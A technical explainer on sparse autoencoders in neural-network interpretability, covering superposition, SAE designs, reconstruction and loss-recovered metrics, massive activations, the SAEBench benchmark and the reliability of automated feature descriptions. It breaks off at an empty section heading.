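# How reliable are the features that sparse autoencoders find in neural networks?

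## Sparse autoencoders and what it means to find a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger neural network as a short list of active units, out of thousands or millions of possible ones. Researchers train an SAE on a model they want to understand, look at what makes each unit fire, and try to name it. If a unit fires on text in Arabic script and on almost nothing else, they may conclude that the model has an internal representation of Arabic script. After 2023, SAEs became a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers disagree about what the units are and how far to trust their names.

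### Activations and neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, and computes the next layer's activations from these. A list of n numbers can be treated as a vector in n-dimensional space, so an activation has a length and a direction. Most of the theory concerns directions.

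In some parts of a network, each number is the output of one neuron, and some neurons have a clear meaning. Certain neurons in image classifiers, for example, respond to curves and to little else. In language models, such neurons seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. In an older example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and knowing that one of them is active reveals very little about the input.

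Elsewhere in the network, there is no reason to expect single numbers to mean anything. The usual example is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. If you rotated that whole space and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically, but the numbers in the stream would be different. Any meaning therefore has to lie in directions that combine several of those numbers.

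### The superposition hypothesis

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out in detail. On this hypothesis a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as an equation:

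x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, or for short x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. Each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. The strengths are never negative, and for any given token nearly all of them are zero. The number of features m is much larger than n.

A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. This leaves room for a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. However, features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too.

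Three features in a plane are enough to see the price. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the other two, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read how strongly a feature is present, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, and set any negative result to zero. (This is the read-out that Elhage and colleagues used in their toy networks, with the constant term left at zero.)

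| Features active | Activation x | Raw readings | Readings after cutting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ at strength 3 | 3f₁ | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 3, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ at strength 1 | f₁ + f₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three at strength 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, where only one feature is active, the reading is exact, and three features fit into two dimensions without error. When two features are active, the readings are highest for the right pair, but each is half its true value. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

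So the scheme works to the extent that features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters so much to this subject. If each of the three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, an active feature occurs with at least one other in about 2% of its appearances. If each is present half the time, this rises to 75%.

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade in tiny networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always present, the networks represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that one can generalise little from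 them. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and some researchers now dispute it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose the equation is true of some model. A researcher can record as many activations x as she likes, but she doesn't know the directions fⱼ or the strengths aⱼ. Recovering both is called sparse dictionary learning. Neuroscientists were already using it in the 1990s to break photographs of natural scenes into basic elements, which turned out to resemble the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

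There are more unknown strengths than numbers in the activation, so different sets of strengths can produce the same activation. In the plane above, strengths of 1, 1, 0 and strengths of 2, 2, 1 do this. A preference for sparsity selects the first set, because it uses two features and the second uses three. An SAE builds this preference into a network with one hidden layer, whose units are called latents.

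First, the encoder computes a raw score for each latent by taking the dot product of x with that latent's own list of n weights and adding a constant. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The result is z, the list of latent strengths, with perhaps a few dozen non-zero entries out of many thousands.

The decoder rebuilds the activation from z. Each latent has a direction dⱼ in activation space, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the strengths, together with a constant b:

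x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Apart from b, this equation has the same form as the superposition equation, with zⱼ as the estimate of aⱼ and dⱼ as the estimate of fⱼ. The set of all directions dⱼ is the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents.

Last comes the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. In the original design it is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, penalizes the total strength of the latents, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that with no penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating it into features.

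The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training can lower the penalty without making the latents sparser. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1. Second, even when a latent's direction is exactly right, the penalty makes its estimated strength too low, an effect called shrinkage. If a single such latent represents a feature present at strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest when the estimate z is a − λ/2. Much of the later work on SAE design aims for sparsity without this bias.

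The common designs differ as follows.

- ReLU SAEs set negative scores to zero and leave the rest to the L1 penalty. This is the design of Bricken and colleagues.
- TopK SAEs keep the k highest scores for each input and set the others to zero, so they need no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought the rule to language models.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced them.
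- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. A score below it becomes zero and a score above it passes unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combine this with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their total strength.
- Matryoshka SAEs change what the loss measures. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls, and require each to rebuild the activation on its own, which favours broad latents in the smallest dictionary and specialised ones further out.

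Across all of these, the usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

An encoder of this kind is limited because it does one multiplication and applies one threshold, without searching for the sparsest answer. In the three-arrow plane, no choice of weights could make it accurate. To measure f₁ correctly at every strength when it is alone, and also correctly beside f₂ or f₃, a latent would need weights whose dot product is 1 with f₁ and 0 with the other two. But f₁ = −f₂ − f₃, so the dot product with f₁ would have to be 0 as well. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot, since the model's own layers are about as simple as an SAE's.

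The SAE is trained without labels, so nobody marks which tokens are Arabic. It also has no access to what the model goes on to do with the activation. The loss rewards only rebuilding x from few latents. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a premise of the method that each dⱼ will then align with some true fⱼ, but no term of the loss enforces this.

### From one layer to production models

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known early demonstration of the approach. Cunningham and colleagues had arrived at it independently at about the same time. Bricken's team studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that has the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 closely.

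The Arabic-script latent comes from that dictionary. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds so specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Bricken and colleagues say they chose this case because Arabic script is easy to identify by computer. It is a fair example of the method at its best, but less informative about the typical latent.

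For about eight months, it was unclear whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized product, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average. They reported latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code, and could change the model's behaviour by increasing the activation of some of them. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

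Making the dictionaries larger left many latents unused. In the largest Anthropic dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, though Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% by changing the training. Since then, research groups have released ready-made SAEs for open models, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Much of the testing described in later sections was possible because anyone could download them.

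### Three meanings of "feature"

Templeton and colleagues use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE's hidden layer and for a meaningful concept that a network represents as a direction. Most of the literature does something similar, which makes it easy to assume without proof that the units match such concepts. Researchers use the word for at least three different things.

A latent is part of the SAE, so it certainly exists once the SAE has been trained. A direction in the network, the fⱼ of the equation, is supposed to have existed in the studied model before any SAE was trained on it. Whether it does exist is an empirical question. A concept, such as Arabic script, is a human category used to name latents and directions, and it would exist even if no network represented it.

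The Arabic latent does not fire on every Arabic token. Bricken and colleagues found that it did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Where the tokeniser had split a character into two tokens, one latent fired on the end of the character and another on the beginning. One concept therefore corresponds to several latents, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, matches a direction that the model treats as a unit. A direction might also correspond to no existing human concept. Elhage and colleagues imagine, for example, that AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised.

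The middle sense of "feature" has proved hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude the AlphaFold case. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. This is a demanding standard, and SAE training doesn't guarantee that either condition will be met.

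Gao and colleagues call an SAE's unit a "latent", which leaves the word "feature" for what the unit may or may not represent. Bricken and colleagues left open the more basic question of whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers apply afterwards.

### Seven questions about a latent

Bricken and colleagues made five claims about their Arabic latent, each of which needed its own evidence. They argued that it fires only on Arabic script, fires on most Arabic script, has a suitable effect on the model's output, does not just correspond to a single neuron, and has a similar counterpart in a second model. Later work has added to the list, and the evidence on SAEs now bears on seven questions, where a yes to one does not imply a yes to another.

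1. Does the dictionary fit the activations? The usual measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case that shows why fit is not enough. With an unlimited number of latents and only one active at a time, an SAE could cover the whole space with directions and rebuild every activation perfectly, and nobody would learn anything from it.

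2. Does the description match the latent? A person or a language model looks at text on which the latent fires and writes a label. The label then has to predict where the latent fires on text that played no part in writing it. A dictionary can score well on fit while many of its latents resist any description.

3. Would a control score as well? A good match is impressive only if a dictionary with little or nothing to find would do worse. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of their SAEs at random values, and the resulting latents were almost as easy to describe as properly trained ones.

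4. Does another run find it? SAE training starts from random weights. A latent can have an accurate label, and beat a random control, and still be absent from the dictionary that the same procedure produces from a different start.

5. Does it cover its concept whole? Even a latent that comes back in every run may have a gap in it. Bussmann and colleagues describe one for female words and names that stopped firing on "Lily" in a larger dictionary, where a narrower latent had taken over that name.

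6. Does the model use it? The SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent could track a pattern in the text that later layers ignore, however completely it covers the concept. To find out, researchers intervene. In ablation they set the latent to zero and observe what changes in the output, and in steering they add its direction to the activations.

7. Does it beat a simpler method? A latent with a real causal role may still be a poor tool. Someone who already knows which concept she is after, and has labelled examples of it, can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods of this sort may be more reliable than SAEs for such targeted work.

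## Reconstruction and the standard benchmark scores

The most direct test of an SAE is to compare its reconstructions with the original activations. Researchers usually report two scores. Explained variance measures the reconstruction error, and loss recovered measures how much worse the network predicts text when the reconstructions replace the activations.

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a constant guess, the average activation x̄:

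explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the mean activation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance.

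A reconstruction score means little without L0, the average number of features active per input. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) rewrites an activation of n numbers in terms of n directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, but its representation isn't sparse because it uses all n directions. Researchers therefore compare SAEs at equal L0.

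A second problem is that squared error weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much later layers depend on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction of greatest variance had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output used two.

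### Loss recovered

To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers run the network, swap the activation at one layer for its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from there. They then look at the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Loss recovered places the result on a scale between the intact network and one with that layer's activation set to zero:

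loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the activations replaced by zeros is 12.0, and the loss with the SAE is 2.5. The score is (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 95%. But the SAE has raised the loss by 0.5 nats, which cuts the probability the model typically gives to the correct token by about 39%, since e^−0.5 is about 0.61.

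The score makes the SAE look better than it is because zeroing a layer damages the network so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Some researchers substitute the average activation instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 6.0 in this example, the same SAE would score 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Shi and colleagues warn that scores using the two baselines are not comparable.

The best-known example of how much a high score can leave out comes from Gao and colleagues in 2024. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, relative to replacing the activations with zeros. But when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations, the loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute, and the 10% figure doesn't mean that the SAE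 lost nine tenths of what GPT-4 knew.

### What is in the remainder

Researchers call the difference between the activation and its reconstruction the "dark matter" of SAEs. If it were noise, there would be little reason to worry about it. Gao and colleagues raised that possibility because their error curves fitted better with a floor that no number of latents would remove. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, also found a floor. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give their fitted curve for the unexplained share as

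0.186 + 2.708 × m^−0.317

where m is the number of latents. On this curve, going from 16,000 latents to a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and an infinite dictionary would still leave 18.6%. That last figure is an extrapolation for one training method, and a different method might do better.

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error a linear regression could predict from the activation. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, it predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The error vector itself was harder to predict, and the regression captured 15–72% of its variation, depending on the SAE. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as those that smaller SAEs reconstructed poorly.

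Noise in an activation is partly predictable from that activation, so predictability alone doesn't rule out that the error is noise. Engels and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction. In both cases, the network's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added. Adding back noise that later layers ignore should have barely changed the loss, so at least some of the error seems to be information that the network uses.

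It is less clear what form this information takes. The predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that smaller dictionaries had no room for. The unpredictable part stays about the same size in the middle layers when L0 is fixed. A stronger encoder, which searched for a better set of latents for each input, cut the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the predictable part, though this comparison started from a single dictionary. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part is not a sparse sum of directions, in which case larger dictionaries of the same kind will not capture it.

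### Massive activations

Many language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, in a handful of dimensions and at a handful of tokens. These "massive activations" help to create attention sinks, tokens that draw attention from other positions largely regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect on SAEs in ten models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and score very well even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

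The size of the distortion follows from simple arithmetic. Let w be the share of variance in the dominant direction. If the SAE makes almost no error there, then

unexplained share elsewhere ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction holds 99.888% of the variance (w), leaving 0.112% in all other directions. The SAE fails to explain 0.037% of the total variance. It therefore explains 99.96% of the variance overall but misses a third of the variance outside that one direction (0.037/0.112 = 33%).

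Delisle and Tan tested a fix they call bypass. They subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the network. The table gives results for four of their models, all with SAEs of 64 active latents. The added loss is the increase in the network's loss, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

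| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Explained variance, standard SAE | Unexplained elsewhere, standard → bypass | Added loss, standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

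The Qwen SAE has the highest explained variance of the four SAEs and the Gemma SAE has the lowest, but the Qwen SAE has the lowest when the dominant direction is excluded.

Massive activations also distort training. Suppose two latents each point 60 degrees away from the dominant direction, on opposite sides of it. At equal strength, their sideways parts cancel, and together they rebuild the dominant direction exactly. Many other pairs work equally well, and nothing in TopK training favors a single latent that points straight along the dominant direction. On Qwen's largest activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with that direction, which left almost none to represent anything else.

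Such pairs affect which latents look important. Removing one latent of a pair leaves an uncancelled sideways error, so the network's loss jumps. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal raised the loss most had no match in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. An L1 penalty should discourage such pairs, because the 60-degree pair needs twice the total strength of a single aligned latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6% to 95%, at almost the same L0 and reconstruction error. Bypass raised it to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

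Bypass improved the dictionaries substantially only in Qwen, where it cut the error outside the dominant direction by a third. In the other models, it cut this error by 0.8–4.9%. Some of that gain came from the extra number that bypass carries for the dominant component. Correcting the score matters more widely, though not for every published SAE. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% higher than the total error. OpenAI's training code rescales every activation to the same length, which removes most of the problem. For the newer Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about double the total error.

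### SAEBench

By 2025, researchers had proposed a series of new SAE designs, mostly on the grounds that they gave better reconstruction at the same sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, checked whether such gains carried over to anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on the small language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Then they ran eight tests:

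- Reconstruction: loss recovered, with zeros as the baseline.
- Automated interpretation: how accurately a language model's description of a latent predicts which passages activate it.
- Sparse probing: a simple classifier has to recognise a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from only one to five latents.
- Absorption: the test looks for words that the latents for, say, "starts with S" should detect but miss because other latents have taken over.
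- Spurious correlation removal: a classifier learns from biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female. The test sets the latents most tied to gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then tells the professions apart on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation: the test zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists. A good dictionary should harm the classifier for that class and leave the classifiers for other classes alone.
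- RAVEL: the test copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.
- Unlearning: the test forces latents associated with biology to negative values whenever they fire. The model should do worse on questions about dangerous biology without losing accuracy in other subjects.

SAEs that reconstructed better did not reliably score better on the benchmark. Among the largest dictionaries for Gemma, at L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, but at L0 above 200 they were the best at sparse probing with a single latent. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation scores, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. No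 single L0 was best for every test, and Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the eight scores into one.

Some of these tests are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the evaluations in the suite, which Chanin also helped write. Repeated runs of targeted probe perturbation on the same SAE, with 50 latents zeroed, gave scores with a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents zeroed, scores on both tests fell as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping both, which are two of the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs won.

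The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs more than it weakens the main finding. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30–40% for hierarchical designs on absorption, which the audit did not cover. But for SAEs that differ only in a design detail, disagreement between reconstruction and the other tests may be mostly noise. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is the most repeatable measure researchers have, which helps explain why they keep optimising it, whether or not it tracks the quality of the latents.

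### What a good score rules out

If substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the original activations raises the network's loss by only a few hundredths of a nat, the reconstruction preserves almost everything that later layers use on ordinary text. The loss is an average, though, so it could barely change even if the network lost a behaviour that appears once in a million tokens. High explained variance supports only the weaker conclusion that the dictionary covers most of the variation in the activations, and even this requires checking that a single direction doesn't account for most of the variance.

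It is still unclear whether SAEs learn the right latents. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the planted features. Good reconstruction may also depend heavily on latents that people find hard to interpret. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest, and more often near-duplicates of one another.

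Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error can select the wrong dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model with known features and an SAE whose latents match them exactly. When the SAEs were limited to fewer active latents than there were active features, a trained SAE that blended correlated features had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one.

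## Written descriptions of features and how they are scored

Reconstruction scores apply to a dictionary as a whole. To use a particular latent, a researcher also needs to know what makes it fire, and even a dictionary of 16,000 latents is too large to go through by hand. Researchers therefore rely mostly on automated interpretation, in which language models both write and grade the descriptions.

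### From example texts to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source, three-step pipeline that several later studies have adapted.

1. They run the studied model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires and how strongly.
2. They show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages on which the latent fired, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer writes a short description of what the passages have in common.
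3. They give the description to a judge, which can be the same language model, and test how well it predicts the latent's behaviour on a set of passages.

The three common tests are detection, fuzzing and simulation. Suppose the description is "positions in American football". In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. For a passage about a tight end, the correct answer is yes. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. It should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about". In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Bills and colleagues devised simulation, the oldest of the three tests, in 2023 for single neurons. It costs at least five times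 as much as the other two.

Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of more than 500 latents, each on 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. The median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51. A typical description is therefore informative, but the judge still gets about one passage in four wrong. Some latents have no simple pattern in the text that activates them. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the description of its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. A high score also doesn't prove that a dictionary is good, since the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

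The quality of a description also depends on which example passages the explainer sees. Researchers often show it only the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, because the pattern there tends to be clearest, but weaker activations may follow a different pattern. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, the strongest examples of one latent suggested that it responded to buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from its whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and a description based on them scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. For another latent, using the whole range lowered the score. The strongest examples led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while a mixed sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Mixed samples did better on average, but a study that also takes its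 test passages from the strongest activations will not show this.

### Why rare firing matters

Recall and precision measure how well a description matches a latent. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the description covers. Precision is the share of the texts covered by the description on which the latent fires. Which one matters depends on how the latent is used. If a latent is labeled "harmful requests", recall matters when someone takes its firing as evidence that a request is harmful, and precision matters when they rely on it to fire on every harmful request.

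The usual tests are much better at measuring recall. In a balanced test the latent fires on half of the passages, but most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues examined fire on less than 0.1% of ordinary text. Take a latent that fires on exactly 0.1% of tokens, and a judge that is right 90% of the time, both when the latent fires and when it doesn't. In a balanced test, 90% of the judge's positive predictions are correct. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the numbers are these:

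| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts firing | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 100,800 positive predictions (0.9%) are correct. Judging whole passages would raise this percentage, because a 32-token passage has 32 chances to contain a token on which the feature fires, but it would still be at most 23%.

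A test with 100 non-firing passages is also too small to tell a good description from a poor one at these rates. If the judge wrongly predicts firing on 1% of non-firing passages, it has a 37% chance of getting all 100 right, and the description will look flawless on them. But across all tokens of ordinary text, only about 8% of the judge's positive predictions would be correct.

Random non-firing passages also make the test too easy. If a latent fires on one word in one kind of context, a random passage will rarely contain the word at all, so the test can't show whether the context matters. A better test includes near misses. Delisle and Tan, for instance, add passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. They also have two language models write descriptions and judge only each other's.

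### Labels that are too broad

When a latent fails to fire on text that its description covers, the description may be too broad, or the latent may miss some cases of the concept it represents. A better explainer can fix the description, but fixing the latent requires changing the SAE.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) gives an example of a broad label, in which a latent fires on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the dataset, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the description. The description will still get a perfect score, because the test passages come from the same dataset.

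Their own system classifies text as human or AI-written using only latents whose descriptions score well. To check the descriptions, they asked language models to turn a subset into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a computer can match exactly, and compared the matches with the places where the latents fired. About half of these descriptions had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 99.5 out of 100. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal and probably easy to pass, because many of the most predictive latents in the study respond to a single word or punctuation mark, such as "thorough" or an opening square bracket, which is much easier to capture in a search pattern than an abstract theme.

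Another way to expose a broad label is to have a language model write new texts from it and see whether the latent fires on them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for labels from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of SAE latents. One latent in Gemma-2-9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The latent did not fire at all on a sample text about HTML, but it fired strongly on text about the programming language Dart and its library Flutter.

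GPT-5's label for a latent in Llama-3.1-8B described third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The latent fired on the word "Hates" in film titles, but not on an ordinary sentence full of such verbs. The label fits "Hates" but also covers a vast number of words that don't activate the latent. A fuzzing test could easily miss this if the wrongly marked words were mostly nouns and prepositions.

Even an accurate label may fail to single out one latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 latents that human experts had labelled in two small language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 latents. On average, knowing a latent's label left as much uncertainty about which latent it was as a choice among about seven.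 Detection can't reveal this overlap because it tests a description only against its own latent. McCann proposes testing each description on pairs of texts, where the described latent fires on one and a similar latent fires on the other. A description that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5.

The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary. The labels in the sample are mostly about grammatical number and gender, so many of the latents are closely related, and McCann counts latents from different layers and models together.

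### Latents with gaps

To show that a latent has gaps, a researcher has to rule out that its description is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by not using a description. They collect 15 short texts on which a latent fires and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

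In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, most of the tested latents did well. But of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer. Serious gaps were therefore uncommon among these latents. These gaps would be hard to find by reading examples, because the examples include only texts on which the latent fired.

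The result depends on whether the new texts resemble the old ones. Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts with a latent's examples, without telling them which texts were artificial. The raters judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent seemed unrelated to its examples. The sample is small, but it supports the conclusion that the latents themselves have gaps.

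Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. It also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues designed partly to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. One known cause is absorption by narrower latents.

These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and any that often stopped firing when they shortened the surrounding text. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the million-latent dictionary, only 2,061 remained. Nobody knows how sensitive the excluded latents are.

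### When the metrics disagree

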